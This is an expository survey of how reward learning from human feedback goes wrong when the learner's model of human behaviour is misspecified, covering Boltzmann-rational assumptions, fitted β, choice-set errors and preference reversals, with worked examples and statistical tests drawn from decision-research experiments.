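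Three bets show the difference between the two standards. Suppose the P-bet is worth £7.50, a third bet £7.20 and the $-bet £7.00, and that the response mode adds 20p to the third bet. The inferred values are then £7.50, £7.40 and £7.00, so the bets remain in the correct order. But a coin toss between the P-bet and the $-bet is worth £7.25 on average, which is more than the third bet's true value of £7.20, and the learner prefers the third bet because it values it at £7.40. A wrong β would have multiplied all the differences by the same factor, so it would not have reversed this comparison. Such comparisons matter when a system cannot take the best option.

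The result that a learner can tolerate a wrong β does not hold when the learner pools prices and choices, because β then affects how much weight the choices receive.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no notion of equivalence with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are largely unrelated. It ignores changes that do not affect the ranking, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

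They then give a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness that applies to models, including the Boltzmann-rational one, in which rewards that produce the same behaviour always rank policies in the same way. Such a model f is ε-robust to g exactly when g is equivalent to altering the true reward by a distance of at most ε and then behaving as f predicts. If g has this form, a learner that assumes f recovers the altered reward, which is within ε of the true one. Conversely, if f is ε-robust to g, the alteration can be defined as replacing each true reward with the one the learner infers from the behaviour under g, and robustness ensures that the two are at most ε apart.

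An effect that belongs to the option fits this description exactly, since people with reward r behave as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts for r + bz. Whether the condition holds then depends on how far r + bz is from r, and there will always be some people for whom the two are as far apart as possible. Suppose choosing adds 2 to the log-odds of the $-bet. A person who truly prefers the P-bet by 1 will appear to prefer the $-bet by 1, an exact reversal. A person who prefers the P-bet by 10 will appear to prefer it by 8, and the learner will still rank the bets correctly. The model is therefore not robust to this effect over all possible rewards, but it would be if we knew every true preference between the two bets was stronger than 2.

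### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model used for inverse reinforcement learning can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They prove that no continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a small error in the reward for every small change in the policy. Hong and colleagues measure error differently, which is why their Theorem 3 seems to contradict this result.

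If someone values the P-bet one penny more than the $-bet, and choosing adds 2p to the $-bet's apparent value, they choose the P-bet 49.75% of the time instead of 50.25%, a KL divergence of only 0.00005. The learner infers a difference of −1p instead of +1p. The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is only 0.0004, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred reward ranks the bets in the opposite order. Acting on the inferred reward loses only a penny, which is the whole difference in value between the bets.

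Requiring rewards to be large would not remove such cases. Adding a large constant to a reward makes it large without affecting any decision, and the differences that matter can still be tiny.

The papers also disagree about discounting. Hong and colleagues bound the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error in it, however small, can produce a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95. If we add 950 to the reward for one step and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next, the total does not change for this person, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which version of the reward is right. But with a discount factor of 0.96, the change is worth 950 − 960 = −10, which may be enough to reverse a decision. Larger amounts would make an even smaller error in the discount factor just as harmful.

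Strong log-concavity rules out pairs of different rewards that produce the same behaviour. If moving from one reward to the other leaves behaviour the same, the log-probability of each action is flat in that direction, so no positive c satisfies the condition. The gridworld experiments avoided this problem because the learner could vary only the reward for the goal and could not move reward from one step to another.

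Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for misjudged probabilities, which is closer to the subject of bets. Suppose a person pricing a bet with a one-in-three chance of winning treats the chance as one in two, and we infer from their answers that they value the bet at 8. A reward of 16 for winning and 0 for losing would explain this, as would 0 for winning and 16 for losing. At the true probabilities, the bet is worth 5.33 under the first explanation and 10.67 under the second. A developer who knows that people prefer winning can dismiss the second explanation. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restrictions.

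Their definition is also worst-case, so a single possible reward is enough to make a model fail. They suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards to make claims that hold with high probability. For response modes, this would mean using data to estimate how many real comparisons are close enough for the effect to reverse them.

### Whether comparisons are better than ratings

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be less biased. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, examine this preference mathematically for one-step decisions. They start from a common model in which a rating equals an option's true reward plus a bias specific to that option and random noise. They reject this model partly because the bias could give an inferior option the highest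 average rating, and then no amount of data would identify the best one. In their view, real annotators can still identify the best option on average.

In their own model, bias can therefore stretch or compress the scale but not change the order of the options. In their main example, an option worth r, between 0 and 1, receives an average rating of r², so options worth 0.1 and 0.2 receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. With the same random error, a learner would then need about 11 times as many ratings to tell the two options apart.

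For this example, Ji and colleagues construct problems in which the loss from learning on n ratings falls no faster than n^(−1/4). They also show that the loss from learning on n comparisons falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, if the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At these rates, halving the loss would take 16 times as many ratings but only about 4 times as many comparisons.

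The advantage of comparisons over ratings depends on assuming that comparisons are unbiased. When Ji and colleagues put the same distortion into the comparisons, so that people compare r² instead of r, the advantage disappears. They prove that, for a choice between two options, the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed is less than a quarter of the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever that variance is 4 or less. Since average ratings lie between 0 and 1, this covers noise with a standard deviation up to twice the width of the scale.

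Ji and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that comparisons contain less bias and uncertainty than ratings, because comparisons work better in practice. This is only indirect evidence, and it does not show that comparisons have no directional effect of their own. Their model also cannot produce preference reversals in average answers, because it gives ratings and comparisons the same order-preserving distortion, so both always favour the same option. If choosing favours P-bets and pricing favours $-bets, at least one response mode will lead the learner to the wrong reward, however many answers it collects.

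### Misjudging the alternatives

A learner may also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

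Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across maps containing lava. Each person picked the best route from their own set of options, while the learner assumed a different set. They measured how much true reward the learner lost by acting on what it inferred from the assumed set rather than what it would have inferred from the correct one. The average loss was 0.23 when the learner's set included everything the person had considered plus a better route, and 2.06 when the person had also considered routes missing from the learner's set.

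In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of the person's true preferences. In one simulation, a person had two bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set of possible routes left out the other bad route, and every alternative it included was shorter and crossed less lava. The chosen route therefore looked like the worst option for someone who disliked lava, and the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes and as much lava as possible.

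Such failures were rare. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, and a single run with a loss of 24.7 accounts for about half of the 2.06 average. The sets were also mostly random, not based on human biases. In one test with a more realistic bias, where people considered only routes that ended at the goal, the loss was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would give the same answer with either set and each mistake about the sets is as likely as its reverse, in which the person's set and the learner's assumed set are swapped. Swapping them turns any loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. This resembles the way random errors cancel, and it fails for a similar reason if people consistently overlook the same kind of option.

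Response modes may well cause mistakes of this kind. M. K., for instance, priced the $-bet without comparing it with anything. A learner that treats an isolated price or rating as a judgement against all the other options in the data adds comparisons that the person never made. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it is safer to assume too large a set of options than too small a one, but a larger set would not help if the person had no alternatives in mind.

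### Separating reward from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's biases together with their reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result as showing that a learner that seeks the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model will always face degenerate solutions, which fit the data but do not satisfactorily explain what the person wants.

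The construction splits behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. M. K., for example, chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. One explanation is that he has a stable value for each bet and that pricing distorts how he reports it. Another is that he is perfectly rational and values choosing the P-bet when asked to choose and naming a higher price for the $-bet when asked for prices. He might also value nothing and answer out of fixed habit. Or he might want the opposite of what the rational explanation attributes to him and always pick the worst action by his own standards. All four explanations predict the same answers, so further observations of the same behaviour cannot distinguish them.

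Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Suppose the correct account of his reward and biases takes 1,000 lines of computer code. Running that code reproduces his behaviour, so 1,000 lines are enough to describe it. The explanation from habit adds only a statement that he values nothing. The rational explanation adds a few lines that reward whatever the description predicts, and the perverse explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. None of the three can be much longer than the correct account, and they may be shorter if his behaviour can be described more directly.

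Researchers who try to infer rewards from biased behaviour therefore add assumptions about people. Skalse and Abate cite work that builds in specific findings from psychology, such as how people discount delayed rewards or respond to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the biases from demonstrations in several similar tasks but, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

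If we assume that the same reward underlies both prices and choices, we can rule out that M. K. values giving different answers to different questions. If we assume that people prefer more money to less, we can also rule out that he values nothing or wants to lose. Neither assumption identifies which response mode distorts his values. Asking people to reconsider can provide further evidence if we also assume that a considered answer is closer to what they value. But some of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed stood by both answers, and for them this assumption does not determine which answer to correct.

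## Simulations of learners that assume random error

Simulations can measure the error in an inferred reward, which the theorems only bound. The researcher chooses a reward, programs a simulated person who pursues it with a known bias, and checks how well a learner recovers the reward from the resulting behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain that they used simulated people because a real person's reward is unknown, so a researcher with a wrong model of human behaviour would have nothing to check the inferred reward against.

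Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including plain Boltzmann noise, by altering parts of the calculation a perfect planner would make. A short-sighted person, for example, ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps, and an optimist exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. Most of the tests used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner started with 64 possible reward functions and updated their probabilities after watching up to 30 steps. It was scored by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. A learner that is certain of the true reward scores 0, and one that considers all 64 equally likely scores 4.16.

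When the learner knew the bias, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation, for example, the learner had to infer which of four weights a driver put on keeping up speed while merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the log loss was 1.38, barely below the 1.39 for a pure guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if that weight was high enough, which gave the learner information about the weight and cut the log loss to 0.69.

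Wrongly assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 reduced the learner's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did, in both the random tasks and the driving task. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting probabilities.

### How a short-sighted person misleads the learner

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person on a small grid can walk to a nearby reward or a more distant one. If they plan at most four steps ahead, they see only the nearby reward and walk to it. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, and such a person would do this only if the distant reward were not much larger. It therefore infers that the distant reward is not much larger, even when it is.

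We can quantify this by treating the walk as a single choice between the two rewards. Suppose that the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, and that the learner starts with all 25 combinations of whole numbers from 0 to 4 equally likely, so the true combination has a probability of 4%. Under the learner's model with β = 10, someone with these rewards would walk to the near one about once in ten trillion trips. After a single such trip, the learner assigns a probability of 80% to the near reward being worth more, 20% to the two being equal, and almost none to the true combination. A learner that modeled the four-step horizon would infer only that the near reward was worth more than 0, and every value of the far reward would remain equally likely.

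Lowering β makes the learner less certain but does not correct it. With β = 0.1, the probability of the true combination falls from 4% to 3.4% after one trip and to 0.5% after ten identical trips. Any positive β lowers this probability, because the person keeps choosing the option to which the model assigns the lower probability. Only β = 0 leaves it at 4%, and then the learner learns nothing from the trips.

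A rough model of the bias can be much better than none. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, for instance that the person gave future rewards too little weight when they actually looked only a fixed number of steps ahead.

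### Estimating β from the person's answers

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a learner could cope with bias by estimating β instead of setting it to 1. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, and the learner inferred how much reward each of the four colours gave. In a calibration phase, each person first pursued four known rewards, giving five answers for each. The learner fitted β to those answers, then used that value to infer an unknown reward from five new answers.

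The measure was regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred reward. A regret of 0 means that acting on the inferred reward is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. In one test, people demonstrated routes while both short-sighted and too focused on the single best moment of a route. The regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the fitted β clearly did better than β = 1, but the results are too imprecise to tell how much worse fitting β is than using the exact biases.

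Fitting β also helped with each of these two biases on its own, though the learner often still did much worse than the one that modelled the bias correctly. It did not help with optimistic people, and regret rose as their optimism became stronger. When Ghosal and colleagues examined why, they found that the best-fitting β for short-sighted people was similar whichever reward they were pursuing, so a value from the calibration phase also suited the new task. For optimists, it varied from one reward to another, and at some strengths of optimism the Boltzmann-rational model did not fit their behaviour well under any reward.

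Fitting β can therefore help when a bias mostly makes behaviour look less reliable. A learner that assumes β = 1 treats such behaviour as stronger evidence about the reward than it is. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, as it did for the trips to the near reward.

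But β cannot represent a preference for one kind of option. With any β of zero or more, the model predicts that people choose the better of two options at least half the time, and that they are equally reliable whichever option is better. Suppose a developer calibrates β on two pairs of bets with known values. The P-bet is better by 1 in the first pair, and the $-bet is better by 1 in the second. Suppose also that choosing adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the $-bet. People then pick the better bet 62.2% of the time in the first pair and 81.8% in the second. The model has to predict the same rate for both pairs, so the fitted rate is the average, 72.0%, which gives β = 0.94.

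That looks like an ordinary person with slightly more noise than usual. Suppose the P-bet in a new pair is better by 0.3. The choices have log-odds of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and dividing by 0.94 gives an inferred difference of −0.21, which has the wrong sign. The developer could have noticed the problem in the calibration answers, because people chose the P-bet about 10 percentage points less often than predicted in both pairs. This shows up in the residuals for each kind of bet, but not in β.

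Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations for five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This is some evidence that β should differ between types of feedback, but the study was small, and the two types differed mainly in how hard they were to give.

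### Learning the bias from data

A learner may be able to work out a person's bias when the developer does not know it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks. The tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The data included the person's behaviour in 8,000 mazes. The rewards were known for 7,000 of these and had to be inferred for the other 1,000.

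For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one. They measured the true reward a planner collected when it acted on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives results for some of the 12 kinds of simulated person. The one who gives in to temptation plans to reach a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way, and the overconfident one underestimates the chance of slipping off course.

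| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Noise and giving in to temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Noise and short-sightedness | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Noise and overconfidence | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Learning the bias helped on average, and it helped a lot with people who gave in to temptation. With overconfident people, it did slightly worse than assuming random noise.

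The network also planned imprecisely. Even with a perfectly rational person, it recovered a reward worth only 86.9% of the maximum, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning algorithm. Although the exact algorithm had no model of bias, it also scored higher than the network for all five kinds of biased person when there was no random noise. Those people usually still reached a good square, which was enough for the algorithm to identify that square. With random noise alone, however, the exact algorithm's score fell to 8.7%. Shah and colleagues pointed out that better neural planners might remove this trade-off.

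The need for known rewards is harder to avoid. Shah and colleagues also tried a version without them, which started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. This worked about as well, but without the rational starting point, the inferred rewards led to only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had identified this problem, in which nothing in the learning process favors the right combination of reward and bias.

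Shah and colleagues then moved the walls of the mazes, kept the rewards in place, and checked how well each version predicted people's moves. The version with the useless rewards predicted 72.4% of a perfectly rational person's moves, while none of the others exceeded 64%. Ghosal and colleagues saw something similar with extremely short-sighted people. The Boltzmann-rational model could fit their behaviour almost perfectly, but many different rewards fitted about equally well, so the learner could not find the true one.

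### Changing what people are assumed to compare

The learner may also rely on a wrong assumption about which question people are answering. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip in which more total reward is earned. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it departs from the best possible behaviour.

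Suppose that every step has a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its destination. One clip shows two steps towards the destination, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. But the second clip leaves the vehicle four steps further from its destination than the first, so its regret is 4 and the first clip's is 0. Under the regret model with β = 1, a person chooses the first clip 98.2% of the time. A learner that assumes people compare total rewards can fit this rate only by assigning the first clip a total reward 4 higher than the second's, although the true totals are equal.

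Knox and colleagues tested the two models on comparisons made by real people in a task with a known reward. They taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, with every gain and cost stated in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

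The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The two models' losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the answers people chose. The improvement is modest, but it affected the learned rewards. With about 18 to 90 comparisons per learner, the regret model more often produced a reward that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually still did slightly better.

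Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the model's rewards led to driving that was worse than random. Comparisons chosen to expose a wrong model's weaknesses can therefore make a large difference to its performance.

The drivers in this study may not have been biased. They could have been answering a sensible question that differed from the one the learner assumed. The same ambiguity applies to response modes. For example, a person who prices a bet may be reporting what they could sell it for, while the learner treats the price as a measure of how much they would enjoy having it.

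### Giving less weight to suspect answers

A newer approach keeps the Boltzmann-rational model but gives each comparison its own β. In May 2026, Horter and colleagues published a method in which a language model judges how likely it is that a human's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. If D is the judge's estimate of that probability, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. An answer with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

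The questions came from two multiple-choice sets designed to provoke biases, BRU and CogBias. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases after the questions on stereotyping were removed. Each question became a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. A typical example describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people pick the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first.

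Horter and colleagues generated the training labels instead of collecting them from human annotators. By default, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a language model to score well on it. Their main measure was how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

On CogBias, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before this training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced its accuracy to 1.8%, and other fixed or random values gave similarly poor results. On BRU, accuracy was 49.2% with the adjusted β and around 10% with the fixed values, but the test set had only 21 questions and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

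### When a lower weight corrects the sign

A single pair shows why these fixed values fail and how low the weight must be. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. One label favours the correct answer and has a weight of 1, and three labels favour the biased answer and have a weight of b. The learner maximises

log s(d) + 3b log s(−d)

where s is the logistic function. Setting the derivative to zero gives s(−d) = 3b s(d), and therefore

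d = −ln(3b)

The fitted difference is positive only if b is below 1/3. It is −1.10 with b = 1 and +1.20 with b = 0.1. Horter and colleagues multiply the reward difference by β inside the logistic function instead of putting β in front of the logarithm. This changes the size of the fitted difference but not the threshold. At d = 0, the slope of their loss is (3b − 1)/2, so increasing d from zero reduces the loss only if b is below 1/3.

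If all four labels have the same weight, the biased ones still outnumber the correct one three to one, however low that weight is. When β is inside the logistic function, lowering it for every label makes the error larger, because it takes a bigger reward difference to reproduce the same 25% choice rate. At β = 0.1, the fitted difference would be −11 instead of −1.1 if training ran until it converged.

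With m biased labels for each correct one, the threshold is 1/m. Horter and colleagues tried three fixed ratios on CogBias.

| Biased to correct labels | Biased labels need a weight below | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1/3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1/5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results with β = 1 fit the calculation well. Evenly split labels leave the model close to chance, and a majority of biased labels makes it give the biased answer almost every time. The decline in the last column is harder to explain from a single pair, because the judge makes mistakes and the reward model generalises across questions.

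The judge has to identify which answer is biased, not just recognise that a question invites bias. In a test on BRU, Horter and colleagues set β from the question alone, so both answers received the same weight. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with β fixed at 1. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%.

On CogBias, the judge sometimes consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse the judge's scores. After this correction, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. They note that a poor judge did not reduce accuracy, but with β = 1 the model was already wrong on about 98% of the questions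 overall, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen further.

A judge can use probability theory to identify the wrong answer about Linda's job, but has no comparable way to tell whether M. K.'s choice or his price was the mistake. The developer would therefore have to pick a response mode to distrust and give less weight to the answers that mode makes more likely.

Even then, the right weight depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier example, the P-bet was truly better by 0.5, but choosing added 2 to the log-odds of the $-bet, so people's choices implied a difference of −1.5. Multiplying the weight of every $-bet choice by b adds −ln b to the fitted difference. To get back to 0.5, the developer needs b = exp(−2), or about 0.135, and has to know that the effect is 2 to pick that value. A weight of 0.05 would overcorrect, to +1.5. If the effect were so strong that everyone chose the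 $-bet, the fit would favor the $-bet at any positive weight, even though the P-bet was better.

### Planning errors and response modes

Most of the biases in these experiments affect how people plan or reason. The simulated people never choose between options and then price or rate the same options, with a different distortion in each task. The reported accuracies and regrets therefore do not measure how much a preference reversal would damage a reward model.

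In the closest comparison, Ghosal and colleagues had short-sighted people demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or say when a robot should stop. Fitting β helped with demonstrations and comparisons but made little difference with stop commands. Ghosal and colleagues also point out that someone with false beliefs about how the robot moves will give misleading demonstrations but can still compare two completed routes. One bias can thus distort some types of feedback but not others.

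When people have to imagine the outcomes they are comparing, mistaken beliefs can affect their comparisons too. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 participants to help a character plan routes past cliffs. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, but kept the goal the same. No participant saw the character carry out a plan. Participants' beliefs about the ground influenced their comparisons of routes, as well as their corrections and interventions. If people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is slippery, a learner that assumes they know the terrain may infer that they like long routes.

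In both studies, a person brings the same mistaken belief or short-sightedness to every task. With preference reversals, the task itself seems to introduce the distortion, so the person may have no general bias that a calibration phase could detect. Calibrating on choices would not reveal that people overprice $-bets, so a developer would need answers with known values in each response mode.

The calculations about β and weights carry over because they depend only on the answers, not on what caused them. To simulate the consequences for a real reward model, researchers would also need a realistic effect size. They would have to get it from experiments with people, whose answers also contain random error.

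## How preference-reversal studies test for random error

People often give different answers when they are asked the same question twice, so researchers who study preference reversals have had to deal with random error from the start. To test for it, they assume that each person has a single ranking of the two bets and departs from it only by accident. They predict the pattern of answers this would produce and compare it with the answers people gave. The tests differ mainly in the questions people must answer.

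| Test | Answers needed | What random error predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting reversals | One choice and two prices for each pair of bets | Equal numbers of standard and non-standard reversals, but only in special cases |
| Comparing majorities | The same | The bet that most people choose is also the one that most people price higher |
| Repeating the questions | At least two choices and two sets of prices | Reversals recur only as often as the error rates imply |
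| Changing the preference | Choices and prices from groups with different incentives | The more common kind of reversal switches with the preferred bet, if pricing stays more error-prone than choosing |
| Inferring values from choices | Repeated choices between each bet and sums of money, plus stated values | Both sets of values rank the bets in the same order |

### Counting reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic set out the first model of this kind in their 1971 paper. Let p be the share of cases in which the person truly prefers the P-bet. When choosing, people pick the bet they like less with probability r. When pricing, they put the two bets in the wrong order with probability s (a rate here, not the logistic function of earlier sections). The two kinds of error are independent, and each has the same rate whichever bet the person prefers. Every case then falls into one of four cells, depending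 on which bet the person chooses and which one they price higher. Each row below describes one cell, and its probability is the sum of the two entries:

| Cell | Person truly prefers the P-bet | Person truly prefers the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet chosen and priced higher | p(1−r)(1−s) | (1−p)rs |
| Standard reversal | p(1−r)s | (1−p)r(1−s) |
| Non-standard reversal | pr(1−s) | (1−p)(1−r)s |
| $-bet chosen and priced higher | prs | (1−p)(1−r)(1−s) |

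Standard reversals come from people who prefer the P-bet but misprice the pair, and from people who prefer the $-bet but choose wrongly. Subtracting the probability of a non-standard reversal from that of a standard one gives

standard − non-standard = p(s − r) + (1 − p)(r − s) = (2p − 1)(s − r)

Random error produces equal rates of standard and non-standard reversals only if exactly half the cases favour each bet or the two tasks are equally error-prone. If most people prefer the P-bet, most pricing errors create standard reversals and most choice errors create non-standard ones, so standard reversals will be more common whenever pricing is more error-prone than choice.

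Suppose p is 0.7, r is 0.1 and s is 0.25, and a researcher collects 400 cases. On average, 192 people choose the P-bet and price it higher, 88 do the same with the $-bet, 72 make standard reversals and 48 make non-standard ones. The usual test is McNemar's, which uses only the reversals and checks whether they could have come from a 50:50 split. With these counts, its statistic is (72 − 48)/√(72 + 48), or about 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. The researcher might well report a response-mode effect where none exists.

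### Comparing the majorities

The model does rule out one pattern. Adding the first cell to the standard reversals gives the share of people who choose the P-bet, and adding it to the non-standard reversals gives the share who price the P-bet higher:

share choosing the P-bet = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2r)

share pricing the P-bet higher = ½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2s)

Suppose r and s are both below one half, meaning that people report their own preference correctly more than half the time. Random error of this kind then moves both shares towards 50%, by different amounts, but cannot move either past it. Both shares therefore stay on the same side of 50%, as in the example, where they are 66% and 60%. If a majority chooses the P-bet while a majority prices the $-bet higher, the model is wrong.

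Lichtenstein and Slovic found this pattern in all three of their experiments. The first two used imaginary bets, with students naming selling prices in the first and buying prices in the second. In the third, 14 students played for money. They answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round, and only the last answers counted.

| | Experiment I | Experiment II | Experiment III |
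|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,038 | 3,234 | 84 |
| Chose the P-bet and priced it higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Standard reversals | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Non-standard reversals | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chose the $-bet and priced it higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |
| Total choosing the P-bet | 51.0% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Total pricing the P-bet higher | 11.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% |

When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the model's equations for p, they obtained values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.32. No real value of p can produce these results, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. They took p = ½ as the closest possible value, at which the model predicts equal numbers of standard and non-standard reversals whatever the error rates are. McNemar's test then rejected the model in all three experiments, with chi-squared statistics of 338, 167 and 15.6, all above the 3.84 needed for significance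 at the 5% level.

Braga objects in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that this procedure tests only the hypothesis that p is one half. He therefore searched for the values of p, r and s that best fit the data. For Experiment I, these were p = 0.12, r = 0.46 and s = 0, which would mean that nearly everyone prefers the $-bet and prices the bets in the right order, but chooses between them almost at random.

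This version of the model comes surprisingly close, predicting about 418 standard and 55 non-standard reversals. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reports 441 and 32. Random error can therefore account for most of the imbalance, but the model understates the link between choices and prices. Of the students who chose the P-bet, 17% also priced it higher, while 6% of those who chose the $-bet priced the P-bet higher. The fitted model predicts 14% and 10%, because its choices are nearly random and so reveal little about what people prefer.

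Braga's chi-squared statistic for this misfit is 19.8, far below 338 but still large. The model has three parameters and the four cells provide only three independent proportions, which leaves no degrees of freedom. Braga points out that fixing one parameter in advance would free one degree and could only make the fit worse, so a statistic too large for one degree of freedom is enough to reject the model, though a small one would not show that the model is right.

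He obtained 5.4 and 6.7 for the other two experiments. The 5.4 is too low because he used 444 cases for Experiment II, whereas 66 students and 49 pairs make 3,234. With the full number, it would be about 39. All these tests also treat one student's answers to different pairs as independent, which probably exaggerates the significance. This matters most for Experiment III, where 14 students supplied all 84 cases.

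The fitted error rates are hard to believe. In Experiment I, students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". The average was 2.94, and 65% of students never used the lowest rating. Students who chose the P-bet rated their preference at 3.10 when they later priced the $-bet higher and at 3.06 when they did not. People choosing almost at random would presumably have felt less sure, although confidence does not prove that a preference is stable.

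### Repeating the questions

Repeating the choice and pricing questions is a more direct way to find the error rates. If a person makes choice errors at rate r, independently each time, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). In the 400-case example, repeated choices would disagree 18% of the time and repeated price orderings 37.5% of the time. These figures determine r and s without using any reversals. Only p is then left to fit to the four cells, so the model can fail to fit them.

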